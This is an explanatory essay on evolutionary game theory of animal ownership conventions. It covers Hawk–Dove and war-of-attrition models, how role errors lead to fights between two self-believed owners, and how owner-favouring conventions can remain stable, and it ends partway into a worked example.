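# When both sides believe they own it: role errors and escalated fights

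## What is an ownership convention, and what is a role error?

Male swallowtail butterflies of the species *Papilio zelicaon* occupy hilltops in California, where females come to mate. A male that reaches an occupied hilltop leaves after a short challenge. The biologist Larry Gilbert let two males hold the same hilltop on alternate days for two weeks, then released them there together. *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) reports that they fought a long and physically damaging contest.

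The rule that the first male stays and the newcomer goes is an ownership convention. Ownership here means prior occupancy of a territory, web, mate or other resource, and no law or third party enforces it. Each contestant acts according to its role, owner or intruder. A role error is a contestant's mistaken belief about its role. For a butterfly, "belief" means only the internal state that makes it act as an owner or an intruder. A two-owner fight occurs when both contestants act as owners.

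Biologists study these conventions with game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price brought to animal contests in 1973. They wanted to know why rivals of the same species so often threaten and push instead of injuring each other. They looked for an advantage to each individual, whereas the ethologist Konrad Lorenz had argued that restraint protects the species (Leimar and McNamara, 2023, *Game theory in biology*).

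### A contest without roles

The simplest model is the Hawk–Dove game. Two animals meet over a resource worth V, measured in expected offspring. Each can escalate, which means fighting until the opponent leaves or one of them is hurt, or display, which means threatening and leaving if attacked. The loser of an escalated fight suffers an injury that costs C. The two are equally strong, so an animal that escalates against another escalator wins V half the time and pays C the other half. The payoffs to the animal named in the left-hand column are:

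| | Opponent escalates | Opponent displays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escalate | (V − C)/2 | V |
| Display | 0 | V/2 |

If V is larger than C, escalating is the better choice whatever the opponent does, so everyone fights. If C is larger than V, neither a population of pure displayers nor one of pure escalators is stable. A lone escalator among displayers takes V from everyone it meets, and a lone displayer among escalators gets 0 while the escalators lose on average.

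Suppose instead that every animal escalates with probability p. Against such opponents, escalating earns p(V − C)/2 + (1 − p)V on average, and displaying earns (1 − p)V/2. These payoffs are equal, so neither choice does better, when p = V/C. With V = 50 and C = 100, each animal escalates half the time, a quarter of contests end in injury, and the average payoff is 12.5, compared with 25 if every animal displayed.

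Maynard Smith and Price called a strategy evolutionarily stable, or an ESS, if no rare alternative can invade once everyone plays it. Write E(A, B) for the payoff to strategy A against strategy B. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of two conditions holds:

- E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
- E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The stability of a mixed strategy depends on the tie-breaking condition. Every strategy earns the same against a population that escalates with probability V/C, so a mutant that escalates with some other probability p′ is at no disadvantage while it is rare. But once mutants start to meet each other, residents do better against mutants than mutants do against each other, by C(V/C − p′)²/2. This difference is positive for every p′ other than V/C, so the mix is stable.

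### Ownership as a tiebreaker

Suppose every contest has one owner and one intruder, both animals know which is which, and each animal holds either role half the time. Ownership changes neither V nor the odds in a fight, so it is only a cue that the animals can use to decide how to behave. The strategy that Maynard Smith named Bourgeois is to escalate as owner and give way as intruder. Two Bourgeois animals never fight. The owner keeps the resource, and each animal averages V/2 over many contests. What a rare alternative strategy would earn among them can be calculated from the Hawk–Dove payoffs.

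| Strategy in a Bourgeois population | As owner | As intruder | Average | With V = 50, C = 100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bourgeois | V | 0 | V/2 | 25 |
| Always escalate | V | (V − C)/2 | (3V − C)/4 | 12.5 |
| Always display | V/2 | 0 | V/4 | 12.5 |
| Anti-Bourgeois | V/2 | (V − C)/2 | (2V − C)/4 | 0 |

Whenever C exceeds V, all the alternatives earn less than V/2, so Bourgeois is an ESS. The old mix, which ignores roles, is no longer an ESS, because Bourgeois mutants do as well against it as its own members do, and much better against each other. A similar teaching table from the College of the Holy Cross, in which two displayers earn a little less, gives 25 for Bourgeois, 12.5 for a Hawk and 7.5 for a Dove. That table has no row for anti-Bourgeois, the strategy of giving way as owner and escalating as intruder, so it leaves out an awkward feature of the model.

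In an anti-Bourgeois population, the owner faces an opponent that is sure to attack, so it does better by leaving, which yields 0, than by fighting, which yields (V − C)/2. The intruder faces an opponent that is sure to leave, so it does better by attacking, which yields V, than by displaying, which yields V/2. This is the argument for Bourgeois with the roles swapped, so anti-Bourgeois is an ESS exactly when Bourgeois is, as Kokko, López-Sepulcre and Morrell (2006) point out in *From Hawks and Doves to Self-Consistent Games of Territorial Behavior*. A rule based on any other visible difference would be just as stable, such as one where whichever animal faces the sun backs down.

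Yet real animals overwhelmingly favour the owner. In *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020) cite from the survey by Kokko and colleagues a count of 84 species with the Bourgeois convention and one with the reverse. Fabbri and colleagues also ran a Hawk–Dove experiment with people, in which some players got possession of the tokens at stake through a gift, a treasure hunt or a laborious task, while others got only a coloured label. Possession led to Bourgeois coordination and never to anti-Bourgeois, and players coordinated best when the possessor had earned the tokens.

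Maynard Smith's explanation was an "infinite regress", in which animals would spend their lives swapping places and have no time to breed if owners always yielded. Kokko and colleagues tested a version of this by letting the value of a territory and the cost of fighting depend on how often the population fights. Their simulated populations began with no respect for ownership and most often ended in complete or partial respect, but the anti-Bourgeois state was also stable. Other models tend toward the opposite result. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership* (2022) uses networks whose links change over time and finds a tendency toward norms against ownership. Ownership predominates there only when the stakes are high, and then it is no longer a mere convention. The basic game therefore explains how a rule about ownership can hold once it exists, but something more is needed to explain why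 the rule favours owners.

The game also requires the two animals to read their roles in complementary ways. If an intruder takes itself for the owner, both animals escalate and each can expect (V − C)/2, a loss of 25 in the example, even though both are following the convention to the letter. There are two simple ways to model this:

- **One-sided error (θ).** Owners always know their role, but an intruder takes itself for the owner with probability θ. Two-owner fights then make up a share θ of contests between Bourgeois animals. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues (2014) use this version in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, and find that such confusion can make Bourgeois stable under a wider range of conditions.
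- **Two-sided error (ε).** Each contestant independently misreads its role with probability ε. Two-owner fights make up ε(1 − ε) of contests. In an equal share both animals act as intruders, and in a share ε² they exchange roles and settle the matter peacefully the wrong way round.

### Contests of endurance

In Hawk–Dove, a fight harms only the loser, who is injured. In Maynard Smith's other model, the war of attrition, both sides use up time and energy continuously until one gives up. *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* (Grodwohl and Parker, 2023) stresses this difference. Each contestant has a limit to the time and energy it will spend, measured on the same scale as V. The one with the higher limit wins V, and both spend the lower of the two limits.

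No fixed limit can be stable, because if everyone gives up at the same point, a mutant that holds out slightly longer wins every contest. The stable strategy is random, and a short argument gives its form. Holding on a little longer costs a small amount dx and wins V if the opponent quits in that interval. If opponents quit at a constant rate k, the expected gain is kV dx, and going on is exactly as good as stopping when k = 1/V. A constant quitting rate produces an exponential distribution of limits,

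p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V),

with mean V. Helgesson and Wennberg (2012), in *The N-Player War of Attrition in the Limit of Infinitely Many Players*, credit Bishop and Cannings with the proof that this is the only ESS.

About 37 per cent of animals are therefore prepared to lose more in a fight than the resource is worth, and about 14 per cent more than twice its worth. Contests are shorter than these limits suggest, because the less persistent animal ends them. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (2017) gives a general formula for the distribution of fight lengths. When losses rise in proportion to time, the formula yields another exponential, with mean V/2. Each animal gains V half the time and loses V/2 on average by fighting, so its expected net gain is zero and the pair's combined losses average V.

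Parker's dung flies are the best early evidence that animals behave like this. Males wait at cow pats for females, and fewer females come as the pat goes stale. The males' departure times follow the exponential curve, and males that left early had about the same mating success as males that left late, as an ESS requires. The curve alone would be weak evidence, because any constant chance of leaving produces it. Maynard Smith and Parker admitted that they could not explain how often male dung flies struggled over a female or how long those struggles lasted.

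An ownership convention can prevent a war of attrition. Suppose owners will fight until their losses reach some amount M, greater than the resource's value V, and intruders leave at once. No intruder can profit by outlasting an owner, and the average payoff rises from zero to V/2. The reverse rule, in which owners leave and intruders persist, is also stable, as in Hawk–Dove. But if both sides believe they are the owner, each will be ready to fight until its losses reach M.

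### An asymmetry that affects nothing

So far ownership has been a pure label. Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished such labels, known as *uncorrelated* asymmetries, from differences in what the contestants stand to gain from winning or in their fighting ability (resource-holding potential). They doubted that a pure case exists, writing that "No example can be given", because almost any real difference will have some effect on the value of winning or on fighting ability. An owner, for example, has usually explored its territory, settled boundaries with its neighbours and perhaps built a nest, all of which it would lose by leaving.

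They analysed the pure case anyway, where ownership affects neither value nor strength, to answer the objection that owners have too little extra to gain to explain why intruders leave without a fight. That objection fails if a difference with no effect at all can settle a contest. They claimed only that differences in value and strength "need not exist" for a convention to work.

The evidence Maynard Smith and Parker had that came closest to a clean demonstration of an ownership convention was from hamadryas baboons, in which a male has lasting possession of one or more females. Hans Kummer put a male and an unfamiliar female together for 15 minutes while a second male watched, then let the second male in. The second male left the pair alone. Kummer later repeated the procedure with a different female and the two males' roles reversed, and again the first arrival kept her. A simple difference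 in strength cannot explain both results. Maynard Smith and Parker conceded that a difference in the female's value to each male still might, since the first male had already spent effort on her.

In *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, Maynard Smith (1989) compared the ownership cue to a coin toss. Field workers had tried hard to show that owners value the resource more. Maynard Smith wrote that they sometimes do, but that this is "usually irrelevant" because ownership would settle the contest anyway. Most biologists have since come to give more weight to differences between owners and intruders. In 2006, Kokko and colleagues described a consensus, which they set out to challenge, that pure convention explains territorial behaviour poorly because close study usually finds some consistent difference between the two. Leimar and McNamara likewise think that owners mostly win because they are stronger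 or more motivated.

"Usually irrelevant" seems too strong, for a reason given in the 1976 paper. Suppose a population plays the war of attrition and ignores roles, and owners value the resource slightly more than intruders do. Maynard Smith and Parker show that a rare mutant that persists as owner and yields as intruder will spread, while the opposite mutant will not. The difference in value, however small, therefore determines which convention arises. The coin-toss argument shows that the convention, once in place, could survive without that difference, but it doesn't show which cause is at work in a given species.

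### Hard to read, or easy to read and uninformative

An animal can be uncertain about a contest in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may be unable to read the cue, or it may read the cue correctly and still not know who would win a fight. Only the first makes escalation likely. Maynard Smith and Parker use rams' horns as an example. If two rams can each see whose horns are larger, horn size can settle the dispute even if it is a poor guide to fighting ability, because both rams agree on who should leave. If they cannot judge the difference, each may conclude that it has the larger horns, and both escalate.

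When a trait predicts the winner poorly, a convention can even require the likely winner to retreat. Suppose the larger animal wins three fights in four, and the rule is that the larger one retreats. A larger animal that breaks the rule can expect 0.75V − 0.25C from the fight. If C is more than three times V, this is a loss, so the animal does better to retreat even though it would probably win. The rule holds because both animals know for certain which of them is larger.

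A convention can survive misreading. In one of their examples, each animal judges relative size wrongly a third of the time, and the larger animal always wins an escalated fight. The rule "escalate if the opponent looks smaller, display if it looks larger" leads to some fights, but it is stable (no alternative does better) for any C between about a fifth of V and 18 times V.

Ownership can be misread in a way that horn size cannot, because it depends on past events. Two butterflies over a hilltop may have no physical difference that shows which arrived first. An owner that leaves to feed may return to find a stranger that arrived when the place was empty.

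Fights can also escalate when neither contestant has misread its role. Maynard Smith and Parker expected this in three situations: when the prize is large compared with the harm from injury, when there is no asymmetry to use as a cue, and when the population is not at an ESS, perhaps because of recent hybridisation or domestication.

### How two parties come to claim the same thing

Among people, and in some animal cases as well, "both sides believe they own it" covers situations with different causes.

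One party may have the facts wrong. In the standard case, which is the one Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues have in mind, an intruder settles on a territory while the owner is away and takes it for vacant. Both parties follow the same rule, and under that rule only one of them is the owner, so the conflict would disappear if both knew the full history.

The two sides may also agree on every fact but apply different rules. Eswaran and Neary (2013) contrast the legal principle of first possession, under which the first person to claim an unowned thing acquires it, with John Locke's view that ownership comes from labour. If one person stakes out a plot and another clears and plants it, each has a sound claim under one of these principles. More evidence about who did what won't settle the dispute, so they need a common rule or someone to choose between the two.

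These two cases can be hard to tell apart in animals. Suppose a territory holder leaves for a day and returns to find that a newcomer has moved in. The returning animal is the owner if the convention favours the earliest occupant, but the newcomer is the owner if it favours the current one. An observer who does not know which convention the species follows cannot say which animal has made the error. Gilbert's butterflies raise the same difficulty, since each male had held the hilltop on alternate days.

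Finally, one party may know that its claim is false. The closest analysis is Maynard Smith and Parker's treatment of bluff, which concerns apparent size rather than ownership. They compared two mutants that look larger than they are. An "optimistic" bluffer fights as if it were as large as it looks, and so gets into fights it can lose. A "pessimistic" bluffer backs down according to its real size. It never enters an escalated fight, and it can always invade an honest population as long as opponents cannot detect the bluff. Selection will then tend to favour animals that can tell real size from false.

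If this carries over to ownership, a contestant that knows it is the intruder should give up once the other side resists, while one that believes it is the owner should keep fighting. Persistence is therefore some evidence that a contestant believes it is the owner. The evidence is weak, because an intruder that cannot breed without a territory has little to lose and may fight hard for one it knows belongs to another.

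## How much confusion can an ownership convention survive?

When two animals fight because both believe they are the owner, their combined payoff is lower by C than in a peaceful contest. The more common these role errors are, the worse animals that follow the convention do, and above some error rate following it should no longer benefit them. The Hawk–Dove payoffs are enough to calculate that rate.

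An animal has to choose between escalating and displaying before it knows what its opponent will do. If the opponent escalates with probability h, escalating is better on average by

(V − hC)/2,

which is positive when h is below V/C and negative when h is above it.

Role errors matter because they change h, the probability that an animal's opponent escalates. A Bourgeois animal escalates when it believes it is the owner and gives way when it believes it is the intruder. For Bourgeois to be stable, h must be below V/C in the first case and above V/C in the second. A mutant that departs from the rule in either case then does worse than an animal that follows it.

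The limits derived from these conditions are an illustration, not a published result. They assume that two displayers split the resource evenly or, equivalently, that each gets it half the time. They also assume that C exceeds V, that owners and intruders fight equally well, and that an animal can act only on the role it believes it has, not on how sure it is.

### When either side can be wrong

Take 100 contests between Bourgeois animals, with two-sided error at ε = 0.1. Ninety of the 100 owners know their role, and 10 of the 100 intruders take themselves for owners, so 100 animals act as owners. In 9 of the contests both sides do. Those 9 fights involve 18 of the 100 self-believed owners, so a self-believed owner meets an escalating opponent with probability 0.18. For any error rate, this probability is

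q = 2ε(1 − ε).

The other 100 animals take themselves for intruders. Eighteen of them meet each other, in 9 contests where nobody escalates, and the remaining 82 face a self-believed owner. A self-believed intruder therefore meets an escalating opponent with probability 1 − q, and Bourgeois is stable when

q < V/C < 1 − q.

For ε = 0.1 the limits are 0.18 and 0.82, so C must lie between about 1.2 and 5.6 times V. The rule holds throughout this range even though 9 per cent of contests are two-owner fights.

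The convention fails when V/C is below 0.18 or above 0.82. Below 0.18, injury is so serious that an animal does better to display even when it thinks it is the owner, because an 18 per cent chance of a fight is too high. Above 0.82, injury is mild enough that an animal that thinks it is the intruder does better to attack, since its opponent will give way 18 per cent of the time.

As ε rises toward one half, where an animal's belief carries no information, the stable range of V/C narrows toward 1/2. The earlier values of V = 50 and C = 100 give exactly that ratio, so Bourgeois is stable for any ε below one half. This is the most favourable case. At ε = 0.3, the rule is stable only if V/C lies between 0.42 and 0.58.

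Two-sided error does not explain why animals favour owners, because swapping the roles throughout the argument gives the same limits for anti-Bourgeois.

### When only intruders can be wrong

When an owner returns from feeding to find a newcomer in its place, usually only the newcomer is confused. One-sided error describes this case better and affects the two conventions differently.

Suppose θ = 1/4. In 100 contests, all 100 owners and 25 of the intruders believe they are owners. Each of the 25 mistaken intruders meets a real owner, and both escalate. So 50 of the 125 contestants who believe they are owners, or 40 per cent, face an escalating opponent. For any θ the proportion is 2θ/(1 + θ), and V/C must be higher than this for the convention to survive.

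There is no new limit at the top. An animal that takes itself for the intruder is now always right and always faces an owner that will fight, so it does better to give way whenever C exceeds V. Bourgeois is therefore stable when

2θ/(1 + θ) < V/C < 1.

In an anti-Bourgeois population, self-believed owners give way. Of the 125 in the example, 75 are real owners facing an intruder that knows its role and attacks. The remaining 50 are misled intruders and the owners they meet, and in those contests both sides display. A self-believed owner thus meets an escalating opponent 60 per cent of the time, or (1 − θ)/(1 + θ) in general, and giving way is the better choice only if V/C is lower than that. Intruders that know their role meet no resistance, so attacking always pays for them. Anti-Bourgeois is stable when

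V/C < (1 − θ)/(1 + θ).

| Error rate (ε or θ) | Two-sided: either rule stable for V/C between | One-sided: Bourgeois stable for V/C between | One-sided: anti-Bourgeois stable for V/C below |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.02 and 0.98 | 0.02 and 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 and 0.82 | 0.18 and 1 | 0.82 |
| 0.2 | 0.32 and 0.68 | 0.33 and 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.3 | 0.42 and 0.58 | 0.46 and 1 | 0.54 |
| 0.4 | 0.48 and 0.52 | 0.57 and 1 | 0.43 |

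One-sided error shrinks the range of V/C in which each rule is stable by the same amount, but at opposite ends. At θ = 0.1, Bourgeois is the only stable rule of the two when V/C is between 0.82 and 1, and anti-Bourgeois is the only one when V/C is below 0.18. So confusion among intruders favours owners when injury is mild compared with the prize, and favours intruders when injury is very serious. I would not have guessed the advantage to intruders from the usual story about absent owners.

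At V/C = 1/2, both rules fail at θ = 1/3, but Bourgeois already causes more fights than ignoring ownership would once θ exceeds 1/4. Two-owner fights make up a share θ of contests under Bourgeois, while a quarter of contests are fights in a population that ignores ownership and escalates half the time.

With V = 50, C = 100 and θ = 0.3, Bourgeois animals average 10 per contest, compared with 12.5 in a population that ignores ownership and 25 in a Bourgeois population without errors. Real owners average 27.5, while intruders lose an average of 7.5. The rule is still stable because an animal that believes it is the owner meets an escalating opponent 46 per cent of the time, so it gains slightly by escalating, and an intruder that knows its role would lose 25 by attacking. Animals would average more if the whole population ignored ownership, but none gains by being the first to do so.

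These numbers depend heavily on the assumption about displayers. If the intruder gets a share s of the resource when both sides display, instead of half, the lower limit for Bourgeois becomes θ/(θ + (1 − θ)s). At θ = 0.1 this is 0.18 for an even split and 0.31 if the intruder gets a quarter. If a displaying intruder always leaves with nothing, the limit rises to 1 and Bourgeois is not stable at any error rate above zero, because an owner gains nothing by escalating against a displayer, which would have left anyway, and loses on average by escalating against any other opponent.

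### Misjudging size

Maynard Smith and Parker modelled a related problem in which animals misjudge size rather than ownership. Animals come in two sizes, equally common, and each animal judges whether its opponent is smaller, equal or larger. It judges correctly with probability P. If it misjudges an equal opponent, it is as likely to think it smaller as larger. If it misjudges an opponent of a different size, it always takes it for an equal.

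The sensible rule is to escalate against opponents that look smaller and display against those that look larger. If animals judge relative size correctly two times in three and the larger animal always wins a fight, this rule holds for any cost C from 6/29 of V to 18 times V. Against an opponent that looks equal, animals always escalate if C is less than V, always display if C is more than 8/3 of V, and mix the two in between.

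The upper limit of 18 follows from the same comparison between h and V/C. Near that limit, animals escalate only against opponents that look smaller. Two thirds of those opponents are smaller, and they never escalate, because that would take a double error. The other third are equal in size, and they mistake their opponent for a smaller animal one time in six. The probability of meeting an escalating opponent is therefore 1/3 × 1/6 = 1/18, and escalating is worthwhile as long as V/C is higher than 1/18.

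The model changes more when size is an unreliable guide to who wins. If larger animals win only two fights in three, the sensible rule is stable for C between 2/3 of V and 18 times V. A paradoxical rule, under which animals escalate against opponents that look larger and give way to those that look smaller, is also stable. Maynard Smith and Parker give its range as 2.3 to 18 times V, although their own inequalities put the lower limit closer to 2.2. No such rule exists when larger animals always win, because an animal that judges itself larger has little to fear from attacking.

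In their version with perfect information and the same odds, the sensible rule is stable whenever C exceeds half of V, and the paradoxical rule is stable whenever C exceeds twice V, with no upper limit on C for either rule. Misjudgement appears to narrow the range of both rules at both ends, much as two-sided error does in Hawk–Dove, though the comparison is rough because the perfect-information version has no equal opponents.

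This model's tolerance of error does not carry over to ownership. When C is more than 8/3 of V and larger animals always win, only one contest in 72 becomes an escalated fight, even though a third of all judgements are wrong. With two-sided ownership error at the same rate, the figure would be 22 per cent. Most of the difference comes from the size model's middle category, equal size. An animal that misjudges a smaller or larger opponent thinks the two are equal, and at these costs it then holds back. Ownership has only two roles, so an intruder that is wrong about its role believes it is the owner, which is like mistaking a larger opponent for a smaller one, an error the size model rules out.

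### How errors might help owners

So far, errors have only narrowed the range over which Bourgeois is stable. *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited*, by Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt, reaches the opposite conclusion, both for a single Hawk–Dove contest and for a more realistic game with repeated encounters. In the repeated game, mistakes by intruders help Bourgeois evolve where previously it could evolve only if owners were intrinsically more likely to win fights.

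The repeated game has many animals and many sites. At any time each animal is in one of four states:

| State | What can happen next | Payoff if the game ends now |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uninjured owner | Keeps the site unless an intruder attacks, then fights or surrenders | 1 |
| Injured owner | Surrenders to any attacker | α, less than 1 |
| Uninjured non-owner | Searches, and may attack the owner of an occupied site | 0 |
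| Injured non-owner | Cannot search, and never recovers | 0 |

All the animals start as uninjured non-owners. In each period a searching animal has a fixed chance of finding a site, which may be empty or occupied. If a fight follows, the owner wins with probability μ, and the winner may also be injured. After each period the game continues with a fixed probability. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues calculated how likely an animal is to be in each state in each period and averaged over the possible lengths of the game. They used this to compute a table of payoffs for Hawk, Bourgeois, anti-Bourgeois and Dove numerically for each set of conditions.

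The error rate θ enters at only one point. If a strategy escalates with probability u₁ as a perceived owner and u₂ as a perceived intruder, an intruder that follows it attacks with probability

θu₁ + (1 − θ)u₂.

Owners always know their role, but an intruder mistakes itself for the owner with probability θ. Whatever the error rate, a Hawk intruder always escalates and a Dove intruder never does. A Bourgeois intruder escalates with probability θ, and an anti-Bourgeois intruder with probability 1 − θ. Errors therefore make Bourgeois intruders more aggressive and anti-Bourgeois intruders less so.

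In the simple Hawk–Dove derivation, an animal that leaves gets 0. Here it keeps the chance of finding another site, while an animal that loses a fight loses that chance for good. Let W₁ be the expected final payoff of an uninjured owner and W₃ that of an uninjured searcher. With equal odds and no injury to winners, fighting is worth W₁/2 and leaving is worth W₃. This is the same choice as in Hawk–Dove, with V = W₁ − W₃ and C = W₃.

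Neither V nor C is fixed, because both depend on how many other animals hold sites, are still searching or are too injured to compete. A change in θ changes those numbers, so it can shift both V/C and the limits it must satisfy. In the model by Kokko and colleagues, where V and C also vary, waiting for a vacancy becomes more attractive if many would-be owners die fighting. An intruder that knows its role then has more reason to leave, and Bourgeois depends on such intruders leaving when V/C is high. This could widen the range, but the extra attacks also make ownership less secure, so the net effect depends on the size of each change.

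The model also differs in what happens when the intruder does not attack, and it has two versions of this. In an "intrusive" population, if the owner is not willing to fight for the site, owner and intruder are equally likely to end up with it, as in the even split. In an "unintrusive" population, the intruder leaves.

Without errors, intruders in an unintrusive Bourgeois population never attack, so in the model an animal that never defends its site does exactly as well as a Bourgeois one. Bourgeois then fails the strict definition of an ESS, and the willingness to defend can be lost through drift. Mistaken attacks allow selection to act on whether owners defend. In a single contest between equals, selection then works against Bourgeois, as the calculation with s = 0 showed. In the repeated game, it can favor Bourgeois if an owner that surrenders has a poor chance of finding another site,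 or if owners have some advantage in fights.

Neither difference accounts for the result in a single contest. With an even split, equal odds and fixed V and C, the range for Bourgeois only shrinks as θ rises. But the simple derivation does give a range where Bourgeois is stable and anti-Bourgeois is not, which is close to the claim. Without errors, such a range exists only if owners have an advantage. If they win a fraction μ of fights, Bourgeois is stable for V/C below μ/(1 − μ) and anti-Bourgeois for V/C below (1 − μ)/μ, and these limits are the same when μ is one half. With an error rate of θ, the limit for anti-Bourgeois is (1 − θ)/(1 + θ), so errors lower it exactly as much as letting owners win (1 + θ)/2 of their fights. For example, confusion among one intruder in ten lowers the limit as much as a 55 per cent win rate for owners.

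The strongest argument that errors help owners seems to be the one based on confusion among intruders. Kokko and colleagues had complained that earlier explanations of respect for ownership, including one based on decision errors, always relied on some assumption that made owners more likely to win. Confusion among intruders needs no such assumption, but it must be lopsided, since two-sided error gives neither convention an advantage.

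Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues themselves conclude that uncertainty about ownership does not appear to account fully for the extreme rarity of anti-Bourgeois behaviour. One reason for caution is that, in the simple derivation, anti-Bourgeois is the only stable rule of the two when injury is serious enough. *Evolution of deterrence with costly reputation information* (2021) concludes that the basic game cannot explain the absence of anti-Bourgeois without some added difference between owners and intruders, such as how much they value the property. One-sided error is one such difference, but it is probably too small to explain the absence alone.

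### Partial respect

Outside its limits, Bourgeois gives way to a partial convention. With two-sided error at ε = 0.1 and injury mild enough that V/C is 0.9, for example, self-believed intruders do better to escalate sometimes. As more of them do so, escalating becomes riskier, and the population settles where self-believed owners always escalate and self-believed intruders escalate 44 per cent of the time.

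At the other end of the range, where V/C is 0.1, animals that think they are intruders always give way, and those that think they are owners escalate 56 per cent of the time. Both mixtures are evolutionarily stable under the same assumptions as before, and in both an animal is more likely to fight if it thinks it is the owner.

Kokko and colleagues found a partial rule of the first sort in a model without role errors. Owners always defend, and animals without a territory challenge them with some probability between 0 and 1. Challenges become rarer as fights become more dangerous, as animals come across territories more often, and as owners die more often from other causes. Any conditions that stabilise partial or complete respect also stabilise anti-Bourgeois, though the reverse does not hold.

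In a later model from the same group as the 2014 paper, ownership is partly respected because part of the population plays Hawk and part plays Bourgeois. Roles are clear, and the same two animals meet again with a fixed probability w. When a Hawk intrudes on a Bourgeois owner, the two fight at each meeting until the owner loses. After that, the Hawk is the owner and the Bourgeois animal defers to it. On average, ownership goes unchallenged in w/(2 − w) of the rounds between such a pair, or 82 per cent when w is 0.9. As w and the cost of fighting rise together, respect for ownership in the population can increase from none through any intermediate degree.

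Partial respect for ownership is therefore poor evidence of confusion on its own. If intruders challenge owners in a tenth of contests, the challengers may have misread their role, may know their role and be taking a chance, or may belong to a minority that always attacks.

### What "destabilise" can mean

In these models, role errors destabilise an ownership convention when the error rate is high enough, for a given V/C, that a rare mutant with a different rule would do better than animals following the convention. An error rate of 20 per cent on both sides leaves Bourgeois stable if C is twice V, but unstable if C is four times V. A longer or more damaging two-owner fight raises C, so it can destabilise the convention even if the error rate stays the same.

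A stable convention can also do badly. The Bourgeois population with θ = 0.3 has a lower average payoff than one that ignores ownership, yet no mutant can invade it, because selection acts on differences between individuals and not on how well the population could have done.

As long as beliefs about ownership carry any information, some rule that uses them can invade the mixture in which animals ignore roles and escalate with probability V/C, so errors do not bring that mixture back. At V/C = 1/2 and θ = 1/2, for example, full Bourgeois is unstable, but there is a stable partial version in which animals that believe they are owners escalate three times in four and those that believe they are intruders always leave. Fights then make up 28 per cent of contests, more than the 25 per cent in a population that ignores ownership.

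A single fight between two animals that both believe they are the owner does not show that a convention is breaking down. The fight between Gilbert's two butterflies did not change the error rate in the wider population, so the convention there remained as stable as before.

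## Why do fights between two self-believed owners last so long?

An ownership convention prevents fights, so in a population that follows one without error, nobody sees how hard an owner would fight. An animal's reserve strategy is how long or how hard it would fight if the convention failed. This strategy becomes visible when two animals both believe they are the owner. How long they fight therefore depends on how selection has shaped a behaviour that almost never occurs.

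In the war of attrition, intruders stay away because owners are willing to lose more than the resource is worth. Suppose the resource is worth 10 to either side and owners would fight until they had lost 15. A mutant owner that would give up after losing 3 does just as well as other owners, because no intruder challenges it. Such mutants can become common by chance. Once they do, an intruder that holds out slightly past 3 gains almost 7, so intruders do better by fighting than by staying away.

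Parker and Rubenstein pointed out this weakness in 1981 in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. A convention that the owner wins, or that the intruder wins, is stable only if the reserve strategy is damaging enough, but that strategy can drift in a population that never shows it. The economists Nalebuff and Riley (1985), in *Asymmetric Equilibria in the War of Attrition*, raise the same objection to an equilibrium in which one side threatens never to concede and the other always concedes. If the opponent always leaves at once, a mutant that would concede at some later time does as well as a player that would never concede, so the threat is not evolutionarily stable.

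### How rare mistakes expose the reserve strategy

Parker and Rubenstein's solution is that a few animals break the convention, either through mutation or by misjudging their role. Owners therefore have to fight occasionally, so selection can act on how they fight.

Two self-believed owners are in the same position as animals in a war of attrition without roles, where no fixed limit on how long to fight is stable. Selection therefore favours that model's random solution, in which each self-believed owner gives up at a constant rate.

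This random reserve strategy also determines which convention can last. Suppose that the resource is worth 12 to the real owner and 10 to the intruder, that each loses 1 for every minute of fighting, and that mistakes are rare. When two self-believed owners fight, one of them is wrong, but neither can tell which, so the resource is worth 11 on average to each. Their stable quitting rate is then 1/11 per minute.

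An intruder that knows its role does better to leave when it faces an owner with this reserve strategy, as the convention requires. By staying another minute, the intruder would lose 1 unit for about a 1 in 11 chance of winning something worth 10, an expected gain of about 0.91.

Under the reverse convention, owners give way and self-believed intruders have the reserve strategy, quitting at a rate of 1/11 a minute when they fight each other. An owner that stays another minute therefore has a 1 in 11 chance of winning something worth 12. Its expected gain is 1.09 and its loss from the extra minute is 1, so owners start to stay and the reverse convention collapses. This happens however small the difference in value is.

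Parker and Rubenstein's general result is that if the asymmetry affects payoffs, occasional mistakes lead selection to adjust the reserve strategy to a level at which only the "commonsense" convention is possible. Maynard Smith and Parker's model had no mistakes, so they could argue only that a population was unlikely to evolve the reverse convention. Mistakes remove that convention even from a population that already has it.

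One-sided error, where owners always know their role, is a partial exception. Under the reverse convention, an intruder that takes itself for the owner gives way, and so does the real owner. Two animals that both believe they are intruders never meet, so their reserve strategy is never used and can drift as before. This route can remove the reverse convention only if some mistakes make both animals fight under it.

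### Comparing V/K

Contestants may differ both in what they stand to gain from a fight (V) and in how fast their losses mount during it (K). Parker and Rubenstein's rule is to fight in the role with the higher V/K and retreat in the other.

V/K is the time a contestant can fight before its losses equal the value of the prize. Suppose an owner values a territory at 12 and loses 3 a minute, while the intruder values it at 10 and loses 2 a minute. The owner's V/K is 4 minutes and the intruder's is 5, so under the commonsense convention the owner leaves, even though it has more to gain from winning.

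Parker and Rubenstein find that an owner-wins rule may still replace one based on V/K over a range of cases in which the two roles are fairly similar, if owners usually have the higher V/K and an animal cannot tell when it has met an exception. Ownership then serves as a sign of V/K that is easier to assess than V/K itself. This seems the most plausible way for a war of attrition to produce respect for ownership, and it requires only a loose link between being first and having more to gain or less to lose.

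### A worked example

Hammerstein and Parker (1981) analysed the standard model of such contests, the asymmetric war of attrition, in a paper of the same name. According to *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, an Oxford University Press textbook supplement, each animal in the model assesses itself and its opponent before the contest and assigns itself a "winner" or "loser" role. It then draws a persistence time at random from the distribution for that role.

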